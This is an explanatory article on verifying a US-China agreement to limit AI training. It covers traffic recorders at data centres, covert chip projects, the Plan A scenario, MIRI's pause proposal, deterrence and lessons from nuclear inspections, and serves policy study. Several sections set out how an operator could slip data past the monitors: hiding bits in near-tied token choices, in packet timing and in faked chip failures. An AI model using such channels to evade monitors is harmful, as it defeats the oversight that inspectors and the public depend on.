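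Trust is a bigger problem between rival states. If China uses Nvidia chips, it may suspect that their monitoring features also send secrets to the United States. If it uses Huawei chips, the United States may suspect that they undercount. Inspecting the chips would not resolve these suspicions. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon. Because the circuits and layout stayed the same, the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

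Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. Researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends giving much lower priority to building AI chips that two rival states would both trust.

### Recording traffic outside the chip

The alternative is to record the data that passes between the chips and the outside world. Each side then needs to trust only its own equipment and a few simple optical parts, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

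In Cankaya's design, guards and sensors ensure that a group of AI servers can communicate only through certain cables. A glass splitter in each cable sends a copy of the light to a recorder that the inspectors rely on. The recorder computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those out of the building. The operator keeps the original data.

The operator might worry that the recorder also sends out secrets, so a second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the recorder sends. The operator computes the same hashes and checks that the recorder sends nothing else.

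A dishonest recorder could still hide a message in the brightness or timing of its signal. To prevent this, the operator's own equipment receives the hashes and sends them on as a fresh signal. The inspectors might then suspect that the operator has changed the hashes, so a third splitter returns a copy to the recorder for comparison.

When the inspectors pick a hash to check, the operator puts the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the task and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if all three clusters get the same result.

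These clusters need fast AI chips, which may be compromised. Cankaya pairs each fast chip with a simple device that one side trusts. The device gives the chip the task's inputs, then compares the chip's answer with the one the operator claimed. The chip never receives the claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that records traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device also alters the traffic to remove hidden messages. An operator could smuggle data out in the parts of a packet's header that the sender can fill freely, so the device overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a number in secret and the device combines the two, so neither side alone can choose the result. The device also sends packets on a fixed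 schedule so that nobody can use their timing as a code.

Storing a cluster's outgoing data seems affordable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that answered questions at full speed for a year would send out about 1,260 petabytes, even if each token (word fragment) were sent in its own 200-byte packet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Packing the data more efficiently could shrink it by several orders of magnitude.

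Speed needs more testing. The same cluster would send out about 320 gigabits per second, but Cankaya and colleagues have run only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, some 8,000 times slower. The simulation used Python, a slow programming language. Other researchers have built similar traffic-cleaning hardware that handles 100 gigabits per second, and several such devices could share the work.

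A recorder at the entrance makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out, and it gives inspectors reliable records for compute accounting. It does not stop an operator from training the model inside.

### Calculations that do not repeat exactly

Checking a record by repeating the task works best if the same task always gives the same answer. AI chips often give slightly different answers because they round numbers, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,010.

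A chip may add numbers in a different order when it handles a different mix of requests, which can slightly change the rounding. This usually doesn't change a language model's output, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can decide which one the model outputs. All the later text may then differ.

Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, which a dishonest operator can exploit to hide data. Whenever two tokens are almost tied, the operator could output one to mean 0 or the other to mean 1. Cankaya and colleagues use earlier research to estimate that even with careful checking, an operator could hide about one bit in every ten tokens.

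The best solution is to make the calculations repeatable. Many systems already give identical results when the hardware, the software and the number of requests handled at once are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives the same results however many requests the chip handles at once, apparently with little loss of speed. Operators would also have to record which requests each chip handled together.

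Some innocent mismatches would probably remain. Cankaya expects a working system to check millions of tasks a day. If one honest task in 10,000 failed to repeat, a million checks would produce 100 false alarms. Ignoring mismatches would let cheats pass off violations as faults, but treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya recommends that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agree on how far inspectors may investigate an unexplained one.

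### How much data could leak out

The hidden bits matter because an operator could use them to send out a secretly trained model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 560 billion bits if each parameter takes 8. If the inspectors could limit all hidden communication to 5 kilobits per second, sending it would take:

560 billion ÷ 5,000 = 112 million seconds ≈ 3.5 years

By then the model would be badly out of date. At 16 bits per parameter, the transfer would take twice as long.

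Current estimates are much less reassuring. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second and each token carries 0.1 hidden bits, the hidden data totals 40 megabits per second. The table uses Cankaya and colleagues' estimates for three ways to hide data.

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between almost equal tokens | 40 megabits per second | 4 hours |
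| Varying how many packets leave in each 10 ms, on one 100-gigabit cable | 1.9 kilobits per second | 9 years |
| Pretending that chips have failed partway through an answer | 1 kilobit per day | over a million years |

The first figure is a worst case in which the cluster is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. Even so, the operator would have to lose more than 99.9% of that capacity for the limit of 5 kilobits per second to be realistic. That limit allows only about one hidden bit per 80,000 tokens. Exact repetition would achieve this, but slightly better approximate checks would not.

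The operator could also bypass the cables, for example with a hidden radio or by sending signals along the power line. Cankaya and colleagues rely on the guards and sensors around the building to cover those routes.

Even a strict limit on outgoing data would not stop small but valuable results from leaving. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 18,000 bits, so an operator could send one in four seconds at 5 kilobits per second. An answer of that length from a hidden model could describe a software weakness, give the result of an experiment, or help researchers elsewhere improve their algorithms. These limits work best when the forbidden product is the model itself and the operator wants to use it somewhere else.

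### Telling training from running a model

An agreement might let companies run existing models freely but restrict the training of new ones. One way to tell the two apart is to measure how much data the chips exchange. Large training runs must share gradients among many chips, while a group of a few hundred chips can run a model for customers on its own and send out little more than text.

Inspectors could therefore limit the bandwidth between such groups, an idea that Scher and Thiergart have explored. A group of 500 GPUs that produces a million tokens per second needs only about 18 megabits per second to send them in compact form, well within a limit of 100 megabits per second. But at that limit, the 2-terabyte gradient of a trillion-parameter model would take 44 hours to send, instead of 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

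That would make ordinary training across many groups unworkable. Methods that share results less often would be slowed less, but in the earlier example, the chips would still be idle about 99% of the time even if they exchanged results only once every 100 steps. The limit would not prevent training a model small enough to train within one group. At 40% utilisation, 500 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 58 days.

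Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers. The model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. The chips that produce the answers behave much like chips that serve customers. The main differences are that their text goes to another training cluster and that they keep receiving new versions of the model. A recorder could capture both the text and the new versions, but inspectors would have to examine the contents to be sure the chips were being used for training.

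For this reason, Cankaya doubts that broad totals, such as the share of computing time spent on training, would be enough to enforce an agreement. His system would instead let inspectors identify every individual calculation. They could then check that a company ran only approved models, or that nobody used an approved model for a forbidden purpose such as fraud. The second rule is the hardest to enforce because the hardware and the model are legal, so inspectors could find the violation only in the text.

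Training also produces too much traffic for an ordinary recorder. Inspectors could record only the traffic entering and leaving the training cluster, which excludes the gradients exchanged inside it, or they could record random samples of the light in the internal cables. Sampling still needs testing at the speeds those cables use.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

An AI company would not want a rival government to see its models, its training methods or its customers' conversations. In both designs, this information stays inside the data centre, and the inspectors outside receive only hashes.

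Inspectors can work out very short messages from their hashes. If each hash covers one token in a predictable package, they can compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Longer messages have far more possibilities, but Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector with one very fast hashing chip could take a month to try every plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over a larger block of traffic.

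The sealed room is a greater risk because it contains the original data and computers that the inspectors control, so even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room may need only three racks, which makes it much easier to guard than a whole data centre. By default, the only output is a list of the hashes that passed or a list of those that did not.

The inspectors' computer could still leak information one bit at a time through deliberate mismatches with the other computers' outputs, since the operator can't tell a deliberate fault from a real one. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults are acceptable.

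A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya treats it as a backup plan because it isn't yet practical enough for this use.

Customers' privacy also depends on what the inspectors are allowed to look for. Software that can search conversations for signs of fraud could also search them for political dissent. The operator would have to approve each new search program before it ran in the sealed room, but that would not protect customers if the operator's own government wanted the search.

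### How soon inspectors could use these methods

Traffic recorders already exist for other purposes, but those systems don't have to withstand two hostile governments at once. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and time its trading traffic, and telephone companies install similar equipment for lawful wiretaps.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with a comparatively small bill for parts. Cankaya wants a full system to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are design goals, and several parts of the system are missing:

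- Nobody has built a traffic-cleaning device with its functions fixed in the circuits, which would be harder to hack than the programmable version.
- Researchers don't know exactly what traffic enters and leaves a large AI data centre, so the cost estimates could be wrong.
- Engineers have not settled how to install the recorders securely or supply them with power.
- Security experts have not yet tried to break the complete system.

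Even so, recorders could probably be ready sooner than secure chips, which are unlikely to replace today's chips before the 2030s. Recorders can monitor existing hardware, including Huawei's, and inspectors can replace a faulty recorder without replacing the chips it monitors.

They need a host government that admits inspectors and lets them guard the equipment, so they suit an agreement to limit training but are poorly suited to American export control. A data centre in Malaysia that rents chips to a Chinese retailer could in principle install a recorder as a condition of its licence. But the bureau would find it much easier to ask for the customer's contracts, payments and hours of use, and then investigate if they did not look like those of a recommender system.

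## How far a hidden project could get and whether detection would deter it

Registries, inspections and traffic recorders would still miss some chips. The parties to an agreement would have to judge how much a state could achieve with those chips and whether it would risk using them. The most detailed public analysis of these questions is in *AI 2040*, a scenario released by the non-profit AI Futures Project in July 2026. It sets out Plan A, the proposal for the United States and China to trace the world's AI chips and audit each other's data centres. The group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction.

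In the scenario, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) by 2030. The two governments make a deal in 2029 that delays it until 2040. Until then, companies keep developing AI, but they publish all their research, and the governments gradually raise a shared limit on what the models can do.

One side might secretly carry on at its old pace. It could then reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which develop their own successors even faster. A state that got there alone might gain a lasting military advantage.

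### How big the hidden project would be

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that someone might hide. In a summary of the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

The group also estimates how much computing power China could deliberately hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States carried out its part of the plan competently, the group gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the total at the end of 2025, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million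 H100e. The median is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States later discovers the project.

One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller hidden project, with about 500,000 H100e:

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%

Someone could plausibly collect that many chips. Smugglers had probably brought more than that into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e, which was about 3% of the world's total at the time but would be only 0.33% of the total in 2029. The hidden share in the scenario is small partly because everyone else has bought so many more chips by then.

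A hidden project with 500,000 H100e could easily train a model as large as today's biggest. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days and about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than ten times the estimate for training Grok 4.

An intelligence explosion would take much longer. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a state using the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade". That share would be 3 million H100e in 2029, so a project with only 500,000 should need even longer. The basic reason is that AI research requires so many experiments. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development, 200 times as much as the hidden project has.

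### Which assumptions produce the decade

How far a hidden project could get depends on how many chips it has, how quickly its algorithms improve, and how advanced AI already is when the deal begins. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI systems can take over coding from human developers. The group would worry much more about hidden projects if the deal started later, because AI systems might already be speeding up the research.

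Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that the computation language models needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold improvement each year.

A crude calculation, much simpler than the group's own model, shows how much this matters. Suppose the world's developers are one year away from an intelligence explosion and have 100 million H100e for research. With 500,000 H100e, a hidden project would need 200 years to do the same amount of computation. Better algorithms shorten this, because each chip accomplishes more every year. If the computation needed halves every h years, the project's time t satisfies:

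h × (2^(t/h) − 1) ÷ 0.693 = 200

| The computation needed halves | Time with 500,000 H100e | Time with 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 years | 67 years |
| Every 24 months | 12 years | 9 years |
| Every 16 months | 9 years | 7 years |
| Every 8 months | 5 years | 4 years |

If algorithms improve at all, tripling the number of chips saves only one to three years. The speed of improvement matters more. A project with 500,000 H100e would need more than a decade only if the compute required took longer than about 18 months to halve, which is less than half as fast as the trend RAND describes.

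The calculation leaves out important influences on how fast the hidden project's algorithms would improve. With few chips, the project could run few experiments, so progress might be slow, but its own AI systems could speed up its research as they got better. The group's estimate of more than a decade therefore probably depends on the project finding better algorithms much more slowly than the whole field has. That may be right, but it is harder to check than a count of chips.

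Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that the scenario's authors had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could improve the analysis considerably.

Chip lifetime could also change the result. One commenter on the scenario believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If so, a hidden project that needed a decade would run out of working chips unless it kept getting new ones. But the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced only about 0.45% of its Nvidia chips a year, and at that rate about 2% would fail in five years. Older chips probably fail more often, and a secret site might struggle to get spare parts, so the true share of chips lost could be anywhere between these estimates.

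### More efficient algorithms

Some critics think the plan focuses too much on large data centres. One commenter argued that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The number of hidden chips would then matter very little.

Another commenter compared the hidden project's computing power with the human brain's. On one common estimate, simulating what a brain does would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. If someone found algorithms as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million hidden H100e could run more than a million AI systems of roughly human ability. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write such algorithms, but the comparison shows that today's algorithms may have plenty of room to improve.

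Astral Codex Ten accepts that this limits how long any such deal can last. Once a university laboratory has enough hardware to train a dangerous AI, two states that distrust each other can no longer verify an agreement, because either could hide a few small clusters. Plan A is therefore meant to achieve its aims within a decade or two. The governments would use that time to develop AI systems at the level of top human experts, keep them under tight control, and have them work on making superintelligence safe.

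In the discussion of the scenario, one defender of the plan estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make it hard for a small hidden project to keep up. But Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed only a handful of chips. Both claims could be true if ideas that researchers find using a few chips make much difference only in very large training runs, which would limit their value to a hidden project.

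### Published research

Under Plan A, companies in both countries would publish their research, so a hidden project would not have to discover everything itself. RAND warns that stolen or leaked algorithmic insights could compress years of progress, and the project would get such insights legally and for free.

The AI Futures Project proposes making AI progress depend more on chips than on ideas, because a hidden project could use published ideas but not new chips in monitored data centres. Declared computing power would grow while regulators held back new algorithms, so declared projects would improve mainly by adding chips.

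This relies on regulators being able to slow the research. The group hoped that compulsory publication would also help, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that it must share with its rivals. Critics replied that researchers like to publish, so the rule might attract them. A podcast host wrote in the discussion that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, had found this convincing and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

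Another critic described how that could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use. The model also seems slightly more intelligent, though not on standard tests. By the time American regulators raise the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. The regulators have only 200 staff and many other complaints, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement.

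This critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If they slowed the trend RAND describes by that much, the compute needed would halve every 16 months, and the crude calculation would give nine years for a project with 500,000 H100e and seven years for one with 1.5 million. A hidden project would still be slow, but it would probably take no more than a decade.

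The obvious alternative is to restrict what AI researchers can publish. The commenter who worried about efficient algorithms wanted governments to do this, much as the United States has restricted research on radar and nuclear weapons. Under this proposal, researchers would need security clearances, and American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories.

Another participant pointed out that both governments would then still know the best algorithms, and they are the two actors most capable of running a large hidden project. Secrecy would help keep dangerous methods from criminals and smaller states, but it would do little to stop either government from cheating. In its replies, the AI Futures Project also said that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter limits with enough political support.

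### Why MIRI wants a much lower limit

MIRI would stop the AI frontier from advancing instead of letting monitored companies advance it slowly. Its draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. It would also require clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents to be in monitored sites.

A low limit makes a given number of hidden chips more useful to a cheat. A project with 500,000 H100e at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 83 minutes. Under Plan A, it would be competing with declared developers who had 200 times its computing power, whereas under MIRI's draft everyone else would have stopped.

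The AI Futures Project made a similar point in reply to a proposal to destroy AI chip factories and many existing chips. It said a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one under a long pause. By 2040, such a project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The group was not certain of this, and said the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better.

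MIRI's low limit leaves a margin for better algorithms. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will match a present-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP after about four and a half years. If it halves only every two years, the margin lasts about 13 years. MIRI's draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban addresses the assumption that matters most in the crude calculation, but inspectors would find it hard to detect a few researchers working with eight chips.

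Supporters of a pause also argue that a hidden AI would be less dangerous in a world with few other chips. The critic who told the story about the Indian company thought a state with a secret superintelligence would usually need to build robots, weapons and more data centres before it could defeat its rivals. In a world without much advanced computing, satellites would probably detect this construction. Under Plan A, the state might instead be able to seize some of the existing large data centres and robot factories.

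There are intermediate options. A commenter who had helped with the scenario preferred to let research continue but severely restrict the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Larsen is also interested in a version of Plan A that limits computing power more than algorithms, and thinks it would be easier to enforce.

A pause could also begin sooner than Plan A's monitored development. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what chips compute are not ready. An agreement to stop training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would be expensive, but some violations would be easier to recognise because inspectors would not have to work out what a large running cluster was doing.

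Whether MIRI's strict pause or Plan A is better depends partly on how many chips remain hidden. If the parties could rule out any hidden compute beyond a few clusters of 100 H100e, MIRI's limit would keep cheaters far from the frontier, at least until algorithms improved. But if hundreds of thousands of H100e might be missing, their owner would have a greater opportunity under a strict pause than under Plan A.

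### When the risk of detection is enough

A state may be able to hide a project and still decide not to, because someone might discover it later. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, explains for general readers why one country has difficulty slowing down alone. A country that stops while its rival continues may fall behind. An agreement changes this only if each side expects cheating to cost more than it gains:

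expected gain from cheating < chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values a successful hidden project at 100 and gives it a 20% chance of success, for an expected gain of 20. If the state thinks it has a 66% chance of being caught, any penalty worse than about 30 should deter it. If it thinks the chance is only 30%, the penalty has to be worse than about 67.

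The chance of being caught grows with time. A project with a 30% chance of discovery each year has a 70% chance of surviving the year. If the years are independent, its chance of discovery within three years is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |

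So it matters a lot whether a hidden project would need five years or ten. If the chance of detection is 30% a year, a five-year project has a 17% chance of staying hidden until the end, and a ten-year project has a 3% chance. At 5% a year, even the ten-year project would probably stay hidden.

Nobody knows the real yearly chance of detection. The critic who favoured dismantling chip factories put the chance that spies would uncover a hidden project above 70%, and expected the other powers to bomb it. The AI Futures Project also thinks a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered. By 2040 in its scenario, the governments are very confident that no hidden project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors. The group is less sure that a hidden project would be found without such technology.

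The figures in the table are also too optimistic if some projects are much better hidden than others. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless and have a 60% chance of discovery each year, while the other half are so well hidden that nobody will ever find them. The average chance in the first year is still 30%, but the chance of discovery within three years is only 47%, and it stays below 50% however long the search continues. The longer a project goes undetected, the more likely it is to be one of the well-hidden ones.

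Combining detection methods helps less when the same precautions weaken all of them. If satellites, purchase records and informants each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a project in a given year, together they would have a 49% chance. But a state might weaken all three at once by putting the site on a closed military base, powering it with its own generators and staffing it with loyal officers. In the worst case, all three methods would catch only the same careless projects, and the combined chance would still be 20%.

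Verification researchers have proposed six largely independent approaches, partly to avoid relying on any single one. The approaches are most likely to be independent if they use different sources of information. For example, a state would find it harder to control a foreign satellite and a foreign supplier's purchase record than two sets of records from its own companies.

### Whether states would want to cheat

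States might decide against a hidden project even if they thought it could succeed. The critic who expected spies to find most projects also thought that governments willing to accept such drastic limits would be afraid of AI. They might not want a secret superintelligence of their own, since they could lose control of it as easily as anyone else could.

Another commenter disagreed, using a simple two-player model in which each state gains some power over its rival by building slightly more capable AI than is best for both of them. If the states became more afraid, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by slightly exceeding it. The first critic replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating.

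Fear of AI should reduce the incentive for large violations, but it may do little to stop small ones. A general who would never approve a secret superintelligence might still approve a cyber-weapon model just above the limit, especially if he thought the other side was building one.

That suspicion can lead to cheating, because a state that expects its rival to cheat may start a hidden project as insurance, even if it would prefer that neither side had one. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers emphasise that verification can give countries more confidence that others are keeping their commitments. A state that can see its rival complying has less need for insurance, so good verification can reduce the gain from cheating as well as increase the risk.

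### What happens after an alarm

The threat of a penalty deters a state only if it expects other governments to carry out the threat. Those governments would first have to decide whether the evidence of cheating was good enough. The AI Futures Project's estimate is of how many chips China could hide without "unambiguous" evidence emerging, so American officials might strongly suspect even a smaller diversion. Acting on weak evidence could destroy an agreement that both sides were following, but waiting for proof would give a real hidden project more time.

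The mildest response is to ask for an explanation or an inspection. This works best for suspicions that an honest state can easily clear up, such as an unexplained load on the electricity grid. Refusing to admit inspectors makes a state look guilty, but a state hiding 50,000 chips may prefer that to letting inspectors find them.

Next, other countries could impose sanctions by refusing to sell the state chips, chipmaking equipment and other goods. Sanctions can do serious economic damage, but they take time and would do little to stop a project that already had its chips. A ban on chip sales would also hurt China less than a country that has to import all its chips, because China can make its own.

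The honest party could also leave the agreement and resume its own AI development. Under Plan A this would be a strong threat, because monitored data centres would hold hundreds of times as much computing power as the hidden project. A cheat with a small lead in algorithms could lose it quickly once its rival used that computing power.

The same chips would make a collapse more dangerous. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher whose criticism Larsen discusses, compares them to "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect them to an all-out race. Dismantling chip factories would avoid this. The critic who proposed it thought rebuilding the supply chain and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. But during those years, the honest party would have few chips to use in responding to a hidden project.

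Leaving the agreement would also harm the government that left. If both governments joined because they feared that an AI race could end in disaster, each would be reluctant to restart the race. A government that cheats might therefore expect its rival to tolerate a small violation.

Agreements can also end when nobody has cheated. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and its successor, New START, lasted for decades, but New START was suspended in 2023 after Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States withdrew, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. A state may start a hidden project simply because it expects the agreement to fail and wants to be ready.

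### Sabotage and attack

The most drastic response is to damage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such damage already deters rival states, or soon will. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world with AI could begin with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

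Sabotage has an advantage over sanctions because it directly reduces the gain from cheating. A state would have less reason to spend billions of dollars on a project that it expected a rival to destroy before completion. The threat of sabotage does not depend on an agreement, so it would remain if one collapsed.

Plan A would deliberately make such attacks easier, so that if either side openly broke the agreement, the other could destroy the chips before they were much use. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". One critic of the scenario mentions a proposal to put data centres in Mongolia, where China could bomb them.

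The threat of sabotage works better against large, declared data centres, which inspectors can already visit, than against hidden ones, because a state cannot bomb a site it has not found. A hidden site may also be underground and disconnected from the internet. Being offline makes a cyberattack difficult but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, for example, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant that was not connected to the internet.

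Bombing would also risk war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each might doubt that the other would attack its territory over a building that was only suspected of containing AI chips. A threat to bomb would be more believable against a weaker state, or if the evidence suggested that a superintelligence was close.

### Detecting nuclear material in time

The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb (for example, 8 kg of plutonium). How quickly it aims to detect a diversion depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is about a month for separated plutonium, which a state could use quickly, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work.

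The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was based on similar reasoning. American officials wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months, so that other governments would have time to react if Iran tried.

An AI agreement could set its inspection schedule in the same way. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100e would take 289 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 would take three days. An annual check might catch the smaller cluster before it reached the limit, but the larger one could complete a hundred forbidden runs between visits. Inspectors would need to find a site of that size during construction, or stop the chips from reaching it.

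Plan A allows more time because it is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, not a single forbidden training run. Discovering a hidden project in its sixth year would leave other governments four years to respond if the project really needed a decade, but would be too late if it needed only five years.

The nuclear record also shows how much countries can disagree about how much checking is enough. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections each side would have to allow every year. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left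 underground tests legal.

MIRI's draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections in each country every year, far more than either side asked for in 1963. Even that might not satisfy a government that wanted proof there was no hidden cluster. Panda (2026) applies the history of nuclear verification to AI in *Trust, but P(verify)* and advises negotiators not to plan around the worst case. If they insist on catching every possible violation, they may get no agreement, even when a less complete system would catch the violations that matter most.

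For AI, it is harder to say which violations those are. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little from year to year, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling. MIRI's draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100e outside monitored sites. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which would make the chips 2.5 times as fast as in the figures above, such a cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the necessary computation kept halving every eight months, then five years later an equally capable model could be trained in two years with less than a tenth of an H100's computing power, which a good gaming computer could supply. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, slow the research behind these reductions, or accept that the agreement would eventually stop working.

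A state caught running a hidden project could also keep a trained model more easily than a nuclear programme. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can seal it or take it away, but if they find a hidden data centre after training has finished, the state may already have copied the model to another site. A copy on a few hard drives could survive sanctions, inspections and the bombing of the data centre, although the state would still need chips to run it.

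Enforcement would also differ from that of nuclear agreements. Most nuclear inspections take place in countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can report violations to the United Nations Security Council. The most important suspects under an AI agreement would be the United States and China, and both can veto the Council's decisions. If one of them cheated, the other would have to organise the response itself.
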